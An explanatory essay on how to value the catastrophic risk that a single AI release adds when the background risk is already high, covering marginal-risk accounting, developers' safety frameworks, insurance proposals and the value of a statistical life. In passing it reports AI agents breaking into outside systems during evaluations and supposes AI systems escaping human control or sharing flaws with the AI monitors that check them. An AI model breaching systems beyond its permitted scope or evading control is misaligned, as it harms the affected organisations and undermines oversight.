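# Valuing the catastrophic risk an AI deployment adds when the risk is already high

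## The release decision and the terms used to value its risk

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test a new system before release and add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, watching for misuse and limiting who can use its riskiest functions. These measures reduce the chance of severe harm but don't eliminate it, so someone, usually the developer but possibly a government, has to decide whether to release the system despite the remaining risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

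Economists have a standard way to weigh small chances of death against money, and governments use it for decisions about car safety and pollution. In principle, it also applies to an AI release that might kill a great many people. But the usual calculation deals with people whose chance of dying soon is otherwise low. Many AI researchers believe the chance of an AI catastrophe is already several percent or more, whatever any one company does. If they are right, a release adds a small risk to one that is already large.

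When the risk of catastrophe is already high, two intuitions about adding to it conflict. One is that we may be doomed anyway, so a little more risk hardly matters. The other is that people in danger should value every bit of safety more. For example, a patient with even odds of surviving an operation might spend all her savings on a better surgeon, while a healthy person complains about the price of a bicycle helmet.

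In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) comes close to the first intuition when he asks why anyone would build a technology that they think might kill everyone. He suggests two reasons. Developers think that if they hold back, someone else will build it. They may also reflect that they will almost certainly die within a century anyway, whereas AI might greatly extend their lives. The first reason concerns how much risk a release adds. If a rival would release an equally dangerous system next month, holding back prevents very little. The second concerns the value of that risk, since a person with little life to lose may mind losing it less.

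High existing risk can raise, lower or leave unchanged the value of avoiding one more unit of risk. Working out which of these applies requires some definitions.

### Residual, baseline and added risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a system's safeguards are in place. For example, a developer might estimate the residual risk that somebody will use its new system to cause a catastrophe at 3 in 10,000.

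Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe over a stated period if the developer does not release the new system. It includes the risk from other companies' systems, from the developer's own earlier systems, and from causes that may be unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war.

Added risk, which developers often call marginal risk, is how much the deployment changes that probability. It can be much smaller than the residual risk. If the attacker would have succeeded with a rival's system in two of those three chances in 10,000, the release adds only 1 in 10,000. The added risk therefore depends on which other systems are included in the comparison, and developers and their critics disagree about which to include.

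There are also two ways to state added risk. The absolute increment is the rise in the total probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. A release that moves the total from 20% to 20.01% has an absolute increment of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The conditional increment is the chance that the released system causes catastrophe, given that nothing else does.

A little algebra connects them. Call the baseline B and the conditional increment c, and assume that the release leaves all other dangers as they were. People escape catastrophe only if they escape every other cause, with probability 1 − B, and then escape this system too, with probability 1 − c. The probability of catastrophe with the release is therefore

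1 − (1 − B)(1 − c) = B + (1 − B)c,

and the absolute increment is (1 − B)c. With a conditional increment of 1 in 10,000 and a baseline of 1%, the absolute increment is 0.99 in 10,000, so the distinction hardly matters. At a baseline of 20% it falls to 0.8 in 10,000, and at 90% to 0.1 in 10,000, because something else causes the catastrophe in most of the cases where this system would have. Two people who agree on "1 in 10,000" may therefore mean different things, and the gap between them grows with the baseline.

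### How high the baseline is

The available estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are judgements, because nobody can estimate it by counting past catastrophes. They vary with who gives them and with what counts as a catastrophe.

The newest large survey of researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to the Hungarian business article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). In the 2023 survey the median was 5%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes from this range, in *Which Experts Should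 You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading venues, and about 10% responded. As Portfolio also notes, the group thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The question also covers outcomes in which humanity loses control of its future but survives, so 10% overstates the probability these researchers would give to mass death alone. The lack of a deadline in the main question seems to matter less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group randomly assigns different wordings, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and that in 2023 every version produced a median of 5% or 10%.

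Self-selection can move the answer much further. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered nearly the same question before the event, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more precise outcome in its 2026 survey, a catastrophe related to AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is fast and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%. Each figure is conditional on its scenario, so none is an overall forecast. For the fast scenario, the Institute also gives a median of 15% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100. That is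 closer to a baseline as defined above, which includes dangers unrelated to AI.

Some higher estimates use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned 272 experts in late 2025. In the results, published in June 2026, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted more than $100 billion in losses, or serious damage to democracy or privacy, as a catastrophe, so the result is weak evidence about the chance that most of a population dies.

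Informed people differ so much partly because those who give high numbers are mostly thinking about future systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he said that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people. Others point to how people already use AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, head of the nonprofit Evitable, notes that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war.

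Lower risk estimates often start from how hard it would be to kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that people live in widely scattered places and don't all depend on the same infrastructure. An AI-driven process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to reach the survivors. This is a good reason to consider extinction less likely than collapse, but a weaker one for dismissing mass death, because a disaster can kill most people without killing everyone. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey argued instead that smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act.

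The same disagreement appeared in an earlier exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. A group of worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%.

A release can add little risk even when the baseline risk is high. Hubinger also said that the risk from currently available models remained low. Someone with his views could consistently expect a substantial chance of catastrophe this decade and think that releasing one more system like today's adds very little to it.

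### Utility, willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Economists value added risk by looking at how people trade money against safety. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how good the outcome is for a person. Expected utility is the average utility of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard theory, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

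The option with the highest expected utility is often different from the one with the most expected money, because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The benefit of one more dollar is called the marginal utility of money. A common assumption, called logarithmic utility, is that equal percentage gains are equally good. Platypus Economics, a newsletter for general readers, gives the example of a rise from $50,000 to $55,000, which on this assumption matters as much as a rise from $5 million to $5.5 million. A person with logarithmic utility and $50,000 would turn down a coin toss to win or lose $10,000. She would break even on average, but the toss is as bad for her as losing about $1,010 for certain.

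Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a stated reduction in risk. Suppose her wealth is w, her utility if she lives is u(w), her utility if she dies is zero, and her chance of dying is p. Her WTP for cutting that chance by a small amount d is the payment that leaves her exactly as well off as before:

(1 − p + d) × u(w − WTP) = (1 − p) × u(w).

On the left she is safer and poorer, and on the right she keeps both her money and the risk. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take as compensation for bearing a stated increase in risk:

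(1 − p − d) × u(w + WTA) = (1 − p) × u(w).

These equations give nearly the same sum for very small changes in risk but can differ enormously for large ones, since nobody can pay more than they have, while compensation has no such limit. Residents who face a new AI system bear an increase in risk, so WTA describes their situation more closely, although the usual calculations rely on WTP. The baseline risk enters both equations as part of p.

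The value of a statistical life (VSL) is willingness to pay (WTP) for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they pay $10 million in total and prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. No one in the group has agreed to die for that sum, and the person whose life is saved is unknown.

The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) invites misunderstanding. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* proposes replacing the term with "willingness to swap" other goods and services for a very small reduction in the chance of sudden death. The article also objects to the search for one correct VSL, particularly if the amount people would give up per unit of risk changes with the size of the risk. This objection is more serious when the risk is catastrophic.

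In ordinary regulation the calculation is simple. According to Platypus Economics, airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and prevent roughly 5,000 deaths, or $1.2 million per death prevented. US agencies use a value of a statistical life (VSL) of around $10 million, sometimes more, so the benefit is about $50 billion a year, well above the cost.

The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. Parman (2017), in *Valuing Life and Other Non-monetary Benefits*, a set of economics lectures, gives the example of a person who would pay $5,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $50 million. How meaningful such an answer is depends on how well people understand the risk. Parman cites a survey in which American teenagers put their chance of dying within the next year at 18.6% on average, while the statistical estimate was 0.08%. Economists therefore also infer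 the VSL from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers receive in dangerous jobs. They have also built models of how much a society should spend to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

### A hypothetical release

In this hypothetical example, a developer in a country of 340 million people has a new AI system ready to release, with safeguards in place. Releasing it would add 1 in 10,000 to the chance that everyone in the country dies over a given period. The baseline risk, which is that chance without the release, is either 1% or 20%.

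| | Baseline 1% | Baseline 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe with the release | 1.01% | 20.01% |
| Absolute increment | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conditional increment | about 1.01 in 10,000 | 1.25 in 10,000 |
| Added risk as a share of the baseline | 1% | 0.05% |
| Expected deaths without the release | 3.4 million | 68 million |
| Expected deaths the release adds | 34,000 | 34,000 |

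Both baselines are within the range of expert opinion, though the surveys concern the whole world and this case concerns one country. The lower baseline equals the median expert's figure for 2050 if AI progress is slow. The higher baseline is slightly above the mean answer in the AI Impacts survey, which also counted a permanent loss of human power.

The release adds 34,000 expected deaths in both columns, nearly as many as the lives airbags save in the United States in seven years. This is an average over two possible outcomes, since the catastrophe kills either nobody or all 340 million residents. The added risk can seem not to matter at the 20% baseline because it makes the existing danger only one two-thousandth larger. Each resident's chance of survival falls by 1 in 10,000 at either baseline, but the baseline may affect how much that chance is worth to them.

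## Counting how much risk one deployment adds

The example assumes that the release adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe. A real developer has to estimate this number, and the estimate depends heavily on what the developer thinks would happen without the release.

### Choosing the comparison world

A pre-AI baseline is a comparison world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest systems already available. In an invented example, a group trying to build a biological weapon would succeed with probability 1 in 100,000 using only the tools of 2023, 20 in 100,000 using the most dangerous AI system now on the market, and 21 in 100,000 using a new one. The new system adds 20 in 100,000 against the pre-AI baseline and 1 in 100,000 against the post-AI baseline.

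A decision about one release calls for the post-AI figure, because other companies' systems would still exist without that release. The pre-AI figure measures how much danger AI has added in total, which matters when deciding whether the whole industry has gone too far. Readers can easily confuse the two because developers often don't say clearly which they mean. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found the policies inconsistent on this point and recommends that developers state their baseline.

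Developers face the same choice when they set their own limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, contrasts two approaches. A developer using a static historical standard fixes the acceptable risk at one date, such as 2023, and never adjusts it. One using marginal assessment considers only what its system adds to what people can already do. A fixed standard is consistent, but a developer that keeps to it may fall behind rivals that don't. The standard also doesn't account for changes in the danger that have nothing to do with AI. Marginal assessment does, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many systems each add a little risk and the total grows. A careless company can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing something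 dangerous.

A single policy can use both baselines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a pre-AI baseline for one of its thresholds, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A system crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise (for example, with only the best AI models of 2023) require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The policy also allows Anthropic to defend a decision to go ahead by pointing to the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway, which is a post-AI comparison.

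When the question is whether to release a system, the comparison world must also include the developer's own unreleased system. If a company trains a dangerous system and decides not to sell it, staff may still test it and use it for research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Two essayists in the Breakthrough Journal note that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. Refusing a public release wouldn't have prevented any of this. If the question is instead whether to build the system, this kind of danger counts as added risk.

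### When rivals are less careful

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will handle severe risks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of these organisations explicitly or implicitly compared their own systems with competitors' systems: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a comparison could let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similar system with less protection.

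OpenAI has the most explicit conditions. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has a section headed "Marginal risk". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These terms may change. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

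Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Williams and colleagues report that in October 2024 Anthropic added a clause allowing it to lower its required safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

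The version in force since July 2026 omits both that clause and the unconditional commitment it qualified. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay a highly capable system, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a system can make a strong case for its safety. Neither promise applies if some rivals are close behind and careless, which is also when the baseline is likely to be highest, but Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

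Anthropic has replaced the old clause with disclosure and approval requirements. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and defends going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must publish what it knows about competitors' systems, how the comparison affected its judgement, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, not just the chief executive.

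Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a promise conditional on others' behaviour is very different from an unconditional one, and that Anthropic could have made its promise conditional from the start.

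Google DeepMind's September 2025 version has a looser provision. Williams and colleagues quote it as allowing lower security levels when a model isn't meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The company reasons that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

Meta's framework of February 2025 defines a model as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this definition has an odd consequence when two companies each release a model that would enable the same attack. Neither model is critical, because the attack could still happen using the other company's model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

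All these provisions require a company to judge somebody else's product. It can overestimate what a rival's system can do or underestimate how well the rival protects it, and both mistakes make weaker safeguards look harmless. Even a company's own systems are hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection, so it applied that protection as a precaution.

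### How small additions accumulate

The formula for the absolute increment, (1 − B)c, with B the baseline and c the conditional increment, also shows what happens when releases follow one another. Suppose that 50 systems each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and ignore all other dangers for now. People escape only if all 50 prove harmless, so the total risk is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

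Each release looks smaller next to the danger that already exists:

| Release | Risk before it | Absolute increment | Increment as a share of the existing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.10% | 0.100 points | 100% |
| 10th | 0.90% | 0.099 points | 11% |
| 25th | 2.37% | 0.098 points | 4% |
| 50th | 4.78% | 0.095 points | 2% |

Each release adds almost the same absolute risk, but a developer that compares its system with the existing danger will find the fiftieth release far easier to justify than the second. In the hypothetical country, that fiftieth release still adds more than 320,000 expected deaths. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can seem safe when judged by the risk it adds, while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

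Unrelated dangers only modestly reduce the total risk the releases add. If those dangers already give a 20% chance of catastrophe, the same 50 releases add 3.9 percentage points instead of 4.9.

These odds are calculated before the first release. If each system either causes a catastrophe soon after its release or never does, then people who have lived through 49 harmless releases face only the 0.1% risk from the next one. The 4.8% risk from the earlier releases was real, but it has passed. A developer that considers only current risk will therefore never count the full 4.9%, even though its own decisions produced it. Whoever sets the policy for the whole sequence has to add up the risk in advance.

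A limit on each release doesn't solve this, because developers decide how large a release is. A company whose planned upgrade would add 0.5% could ship it as five smaller upgrades of 0.1% each. Critics of marginal assessment also point out that the total grows with the number of companies. Ten developers that each release five systems a year like the hypothetical one, with a conditional increment of 1 in 10,000, would together reach the same 4.9% in ten years. A yearly allowance for the whole industry would solve both problems, but it would require an authority able to divide it among competitors.

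### Additional risk and substitute risk

The calculations so far assume that a release leaves all other dangers unchanged. This assumption is often wrong, because an attacker may only be using the new system in place of one they would otherwise have used.

Williams and colleagues consider a company that lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival. The risk of misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the rival's system, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. The researchers think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely. For instance, an attacker may choose the most famous system instead of the most dangerous one. Two systems with different strengths may also help an attacker more than either would alone.

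Substitution is less plausible for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second such chatbot exposes more people to bad advice. The same may be true of systems that could escape human control. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. The systems could also make matters worse by exchanging code or strategies.

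When risks substitute for each other, counting them one release at a time can miss them entirely. Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous systems, and there is a 3 in 10,000 chance of an attack that would succeed with either. Each company can truthfully say that its own system adds no risk, because the attacker would have used the other. But withdrawing both systems would remove the whole 3 in 10,000 risk. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Precautions at any one mine would not have prevented his disease, but some courts would still hold each mine liable.

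Correlation matters even without an attacker. AI companies use similar methods, so if one system has a hidden flaw, others may share it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the industry's common training method is unsafe. If it is, each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it isn't, none does. Each release then has a 0.1% risk on its own, but 50 releases together have a risk of about 4%, compared with 4.9% if their risks were independent. If the flaw is only 1% likely but gives each release a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, each release's own risk is still 0.1%, but the total is about 1%. In the extreme case, where one unknown fact determines whether all the systems are deadly or all are harmless, the first release adds the entire 0.1% and the other 49 add nothing.

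Correlation can also increase the risk a deployment adds. Developers increasingly rely on AI systems to help monitor and assess other AI systems. If both share a flaw, the safeguard could fail along with the product, making the conditional increment higher than tests of each part would suggest.

Rivals also respond to a release, and their responses may matter more than the system itself. Suppose the hypothetical release makes each of three competitors 10 percentage points more likely to ship a hurried product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing catastrophe. Their responses add about 3 in 10,000, three times the direct risk. Williams and colleagues describe a possible race to the bottom, in which one company lowers its standards and the others follow. Anthropic's argument about unilateral pauses implies that a release can instead reduce the risk from rivals, because if careful developers drop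 out, careless ones lead and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the newest systems. Either argument could be right in a particular market. But a developer that counts the second effect should also count the first, and it has a financial interest in which one it believes. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

### Whether marginal risk is an excuse

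Some critics reject marginal risk as a standard for dangerous AI because they think it makes reckless behaviour sound reasonable. If a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct isn't acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless. Williams and colleagues, who think marginal risk is a sensible concept in general, make a similar point about aviation. It is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has killed more passengers.

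The critics also doubt that the marginal contribution is small. Perhaps only three to ten companies build the most advanced systems. If each is responsible for between a tenth and a third of a danger that threatens everyone, its contribution is still enormous.

This is roughly right when the total risk is low. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing catastrophe, the total is 2.97% and the third developer adds 0.98 points, about a third of it. The calculation fails when the risk is high. If each has a 50% chance, the total is 87.5%, but the third developer adds only 12.5 points, a seventh of the total, because in most cases at least one of the other two would have caused the catastrophe anyway. Shared flaws shrink the contribution further. So a high baseline can make one developer's addition small, but mostly when the danger is already extreme.

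Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the critics are answering a different question. Someone deciding whether to allow a release needs to know what the release would change, so deaths that would happen either way don't belong in the calculation, however badly other people are behaving. A developer that ignored this might spend heavily on protections that save nobody, or withhold a system whose replacement would be more dangerous. Similar reasoning sometimes appears in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk, although Williams and colleagues note that such work is strictly regulated.

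The pandemic example is also less decisive than it looks. Outbreaks at two careless laboratories are separate accidents, so the second laboratory makes a pandemic more likely by nearly as much as the first did. Someone reasoning at the margin would therefore condemn both. The harder case is two companies selling systems to the same would-be attacker, because each adds no risk if the other is already selling.

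In that case, the answer depends on who is deciding. A company with no influence over the other can't prevent the attack by withholding its system, so it should count its added risk as zero. A regulator with power over both companies can prevent the attack, so it shouldn't treat either release as part of the baseline when judging the other. It should count the 3 in 10,000 that it could remove by restricting both. Companies fall in between, because they can lobby, make agreements and set an example. The more influence a company has on its rivals, the less it can treat their behaviour as fixed.

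Comparing a new system with what others have built avoids some of the critics' objections when the comparison sets a minimum standard. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be, overall, at least as good as the existing state of the art. This doesn't permit an operator to match a competitor's worse record.

### Estimating the increment

Suppose a developer has settled on the comparison world and wants to know whether its release adds 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, to the probability of catastrophe. It can't find out by asking experts for the probability with and without the release and subtracting one from the other.

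Surveys of AI researchers show that estimates of the baseline vary by many percentage points. If an expert's estimates are typically off by 3 points, and the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference between the estimates is typically off by about 4.2 points, more than 400 times the increment. Averaging over many experts reduces this error only slowly. To reduce it to half the increment, the developer would need about 720,000 independent pairs of estimates, but AI Impacts found fewer than 20,000 published researchers to invite to its survey. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the experts share.

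In practice, an expert would start from one baseline and adjust it for the release, rather than guess the risk with and without the release separately. The error in the baseline would then cancel out. But her estimate of the added risk would depend only on the adjustment, so she might as well estimate that directly.

The absolute increment is (1 − B)c, where B is the baseline risk and c is the conditional increment. If c is 1.25 in 10,000 and B is between 10% and 30%, the absolute increment is between 0.88 and 1.13 in 10,000. The twenty-point uncertainty about the baseline changes the result by about an eighth in either direction, whereas a tenfold error in c changes it tenfold. People can therefore disagree strongly about whether AI will kill everyone and still agree on how much risk a particular release adds.

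To estimate c directly, analysts break the path to catastrophe into steps. They then estimate the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Here is an example with invented numbers for a single danger, the misuse of a system to make a weapon:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone seriously tries to use the system for mass killing | 30% |
| They get past its safeguards | 10% |
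| The system's help is enough for them to make the weapon | 10% |
| The weapon kills everyone in the country | 10% |
| They would not have succeeded with another system | 1 in 3 |

The first four steps give a residual risk of 3 in 10,000. The last step accounts for substitution, which reduces the figure to a conditional increment of 1 in 10,000. A full model would repeat these steps for other kinds of misuse and for loss of control, and would also account for rivals' responses.

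Different kinds of evidence apply to different steps. Testers can measure how often people get past the safeguards. Biologists can judge whether a system's advice would help a novice, and trials can check those judgements. Nobody can test whether a weapon would kill everyone. The Frontier Model Forum lists expert consultation, forecasting studies, historical analysis and simulated exercises among the methods developers use to work out such sequences of steps. It also notes that most of their risk estimates are qualitative, and that the few numerical ones usually come from expert judgement, because AI has no record of component failures like the one nuclear engineers use.

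The errors multiply along with the probabilities. If each of the five numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, independently of the others, the result is typically uncertain by a factor of nearly five. For the hypothetical release, that gives a range of about 7,000 to 160,000 expected deaths. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 32.

Developers' reports in 2026 supply some of these inputs. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. For each danger, Anthropic's policy requires an analysis of residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, which is the product of the first four steps in the table. Anthropic must add the comparison with competitors needed for the fifth step only when it relies on a marginal argument.

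A system card, which developers publish with a new model to report its tests, is closer in time to the release decision. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main dangers it has already analysed publicly. Even so, a report is only as precise as the judgements in it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A company that struggles to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can hardly distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 3 in 10,000.

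### Borrowing from insurers

Several proposals would give insurers a role because they already price rare disasters. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory AI disaster insurance programme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. Independent experts would provide forecasts as a check on the companies. Trout recommends calculating the fee from effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model that allows for improvements in efficiency. This avoids estimating c for each system, but if the fee depended on compute alone, developers would pay as much for a well-protected system as for a badly protected one with the same effective compute.

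*We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) uses the US terrorism insurance programme as its model. Congress created the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each year, the Treasury writes a detailed scenario for an attack that has never happened and requires insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers get precise coordinates and an assumption about how quickly service returns. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

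Under the proposal, the government would run the same exercise for AI disasters. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the exercise would improve knowledge of likely damage and reveal weaknesses that people could fix now. They also think the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears. They acknowledge that AI disasters could be much larger than terrorist attacks and could trigger one another.

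The exercise is of limited use for a release decision because insurers estimate the losses if the scenario happens, but not how likely it is or how much one AI system changes that likelihood. In the hypothetical release, the loss is already known, since everyone in the country dies, but the probability is unknown. Such an exercise would help more with smaller disasters, where the size of the damage is a large part of the uncertainty. It would also calm fears less than its supporters hope, because a frightening but nearly impossible scenario still produces a large loss estimate.

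Records of real incidents could fill part of the gap. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's reporting system, because insurers lack data on the frequency and severity of losses. Such a database could show how often safeguards fail and how often people attempt serious misuse, the first two steps in the table, but it can't supply the frequency of an event that would happen only once.

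### Whether such small probabilities mean anything

Some people doubt that these numbers mean anything. The chance of a coin landing heads 13 times in a row, roughly 1 in 10,000, can be calculated from a known mechanism and checked by repeated tosses, but the chance that an AI system will kill everyone in a country can't. For this reason, the essayists in the Breakthrough Journal, who have long criticised predictions of environmental doom, distrust precise-looking probabilities of catastrophe and prefer to examine how a catastrophe could happen and what the mathematics assumes. In their experience, new dangers usually resemble old ones, and the useful remedies are more ordinary than either the alarmed or their critics expect.

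This objection is strong against a single number produced by intuition but weaker against a model built from steps, because building such a model requires examining the pathways. Once someone writes down a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, critics know which claim to attack and testers know what to measure. Someone who lists the same pathways without numbers must still decide whether they are likely enough to stop the release.

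Some conclusions also hold when the numbers are very uncertain. If a better safeguard halves the chance that attackers get through, it halves the risk from that path, whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Williams and colleagues note that comparisons between systems can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are unknown. Such a comparison is enough to choose the better of two safeguards that cost the same, but whether either is worth its price depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

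For that purpose, the increment has to be an average over the values it might take. Suppose a developer thinks its release might add 0.1, 1 or 10 in 10,000, and finds the three equally plausible. The middle value is 1 in 10,000, but the average is 3.7 in 10,000, and expected deaths depend on the average. In the hypothetical country, that is about 126,000 expected deaths instead of 34,000. Using the middle value would ignore most of the danger, which comes from the possibility that the release is much worse than it seems. The figure of 1 in 10,000 for the hypothetical release is already an average that includes this uncertainty.

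## Pricing a small added risk with the value of a statistical life

The hypothetical release lowers each resident's chance of survival by 1 in 10,000. To price this, economists multiply the added risk by the value of a statistical life (VSL). With a VSL of $10 million, the price is

1/10,000 × $10 million = $1,000 per resident,

or $340 billion for all 340 million residents. Multiplying the 34,000 expected deaths by $10 million gives the same total. If the country is as rich as the United States, that is about 1.2% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year.

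This calculation does not include the baseline risk, so the price is $340 billion whether the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 1% or 20%. That is right only if the VSL stays the same as the baseline risk grows. The dead-anyway effect is a reason to doubt that it does. People at high risk of death pay more for safety because money they may not live to spend is worth less to them.

### Where the figures come from

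Economists estimate the value of a statistical life in two main ways. Wage studies compare the pay in jobs that are similar except for how often workers die in them. The pay reflects real choices, but workers may not know the risks, and those who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people do. Surveys ask people how much they would pay to be safer. Researchers can ask a representative group about any risk, but the respondents don't actually have to pay.

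The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recently combined evidence from observed behaviour and from surveys. Its review covers 277 studies, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Mortality Valuation In Policy Assessment* (2026). The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* reports that the two approaches did not produce significantly different results. The OECD recommends a value of a statistical life of $8.5 million for the United States, in 2022 dollars.

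US agencies use higher figures. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version in force since March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Inflation explains only part of the gap, since the department's figure for 2022 was $12.5 million. The department calculates each year's figure by adjusting the $9.1 million it adopted in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) for prices and incomes, without re-estimating the value from new studies.

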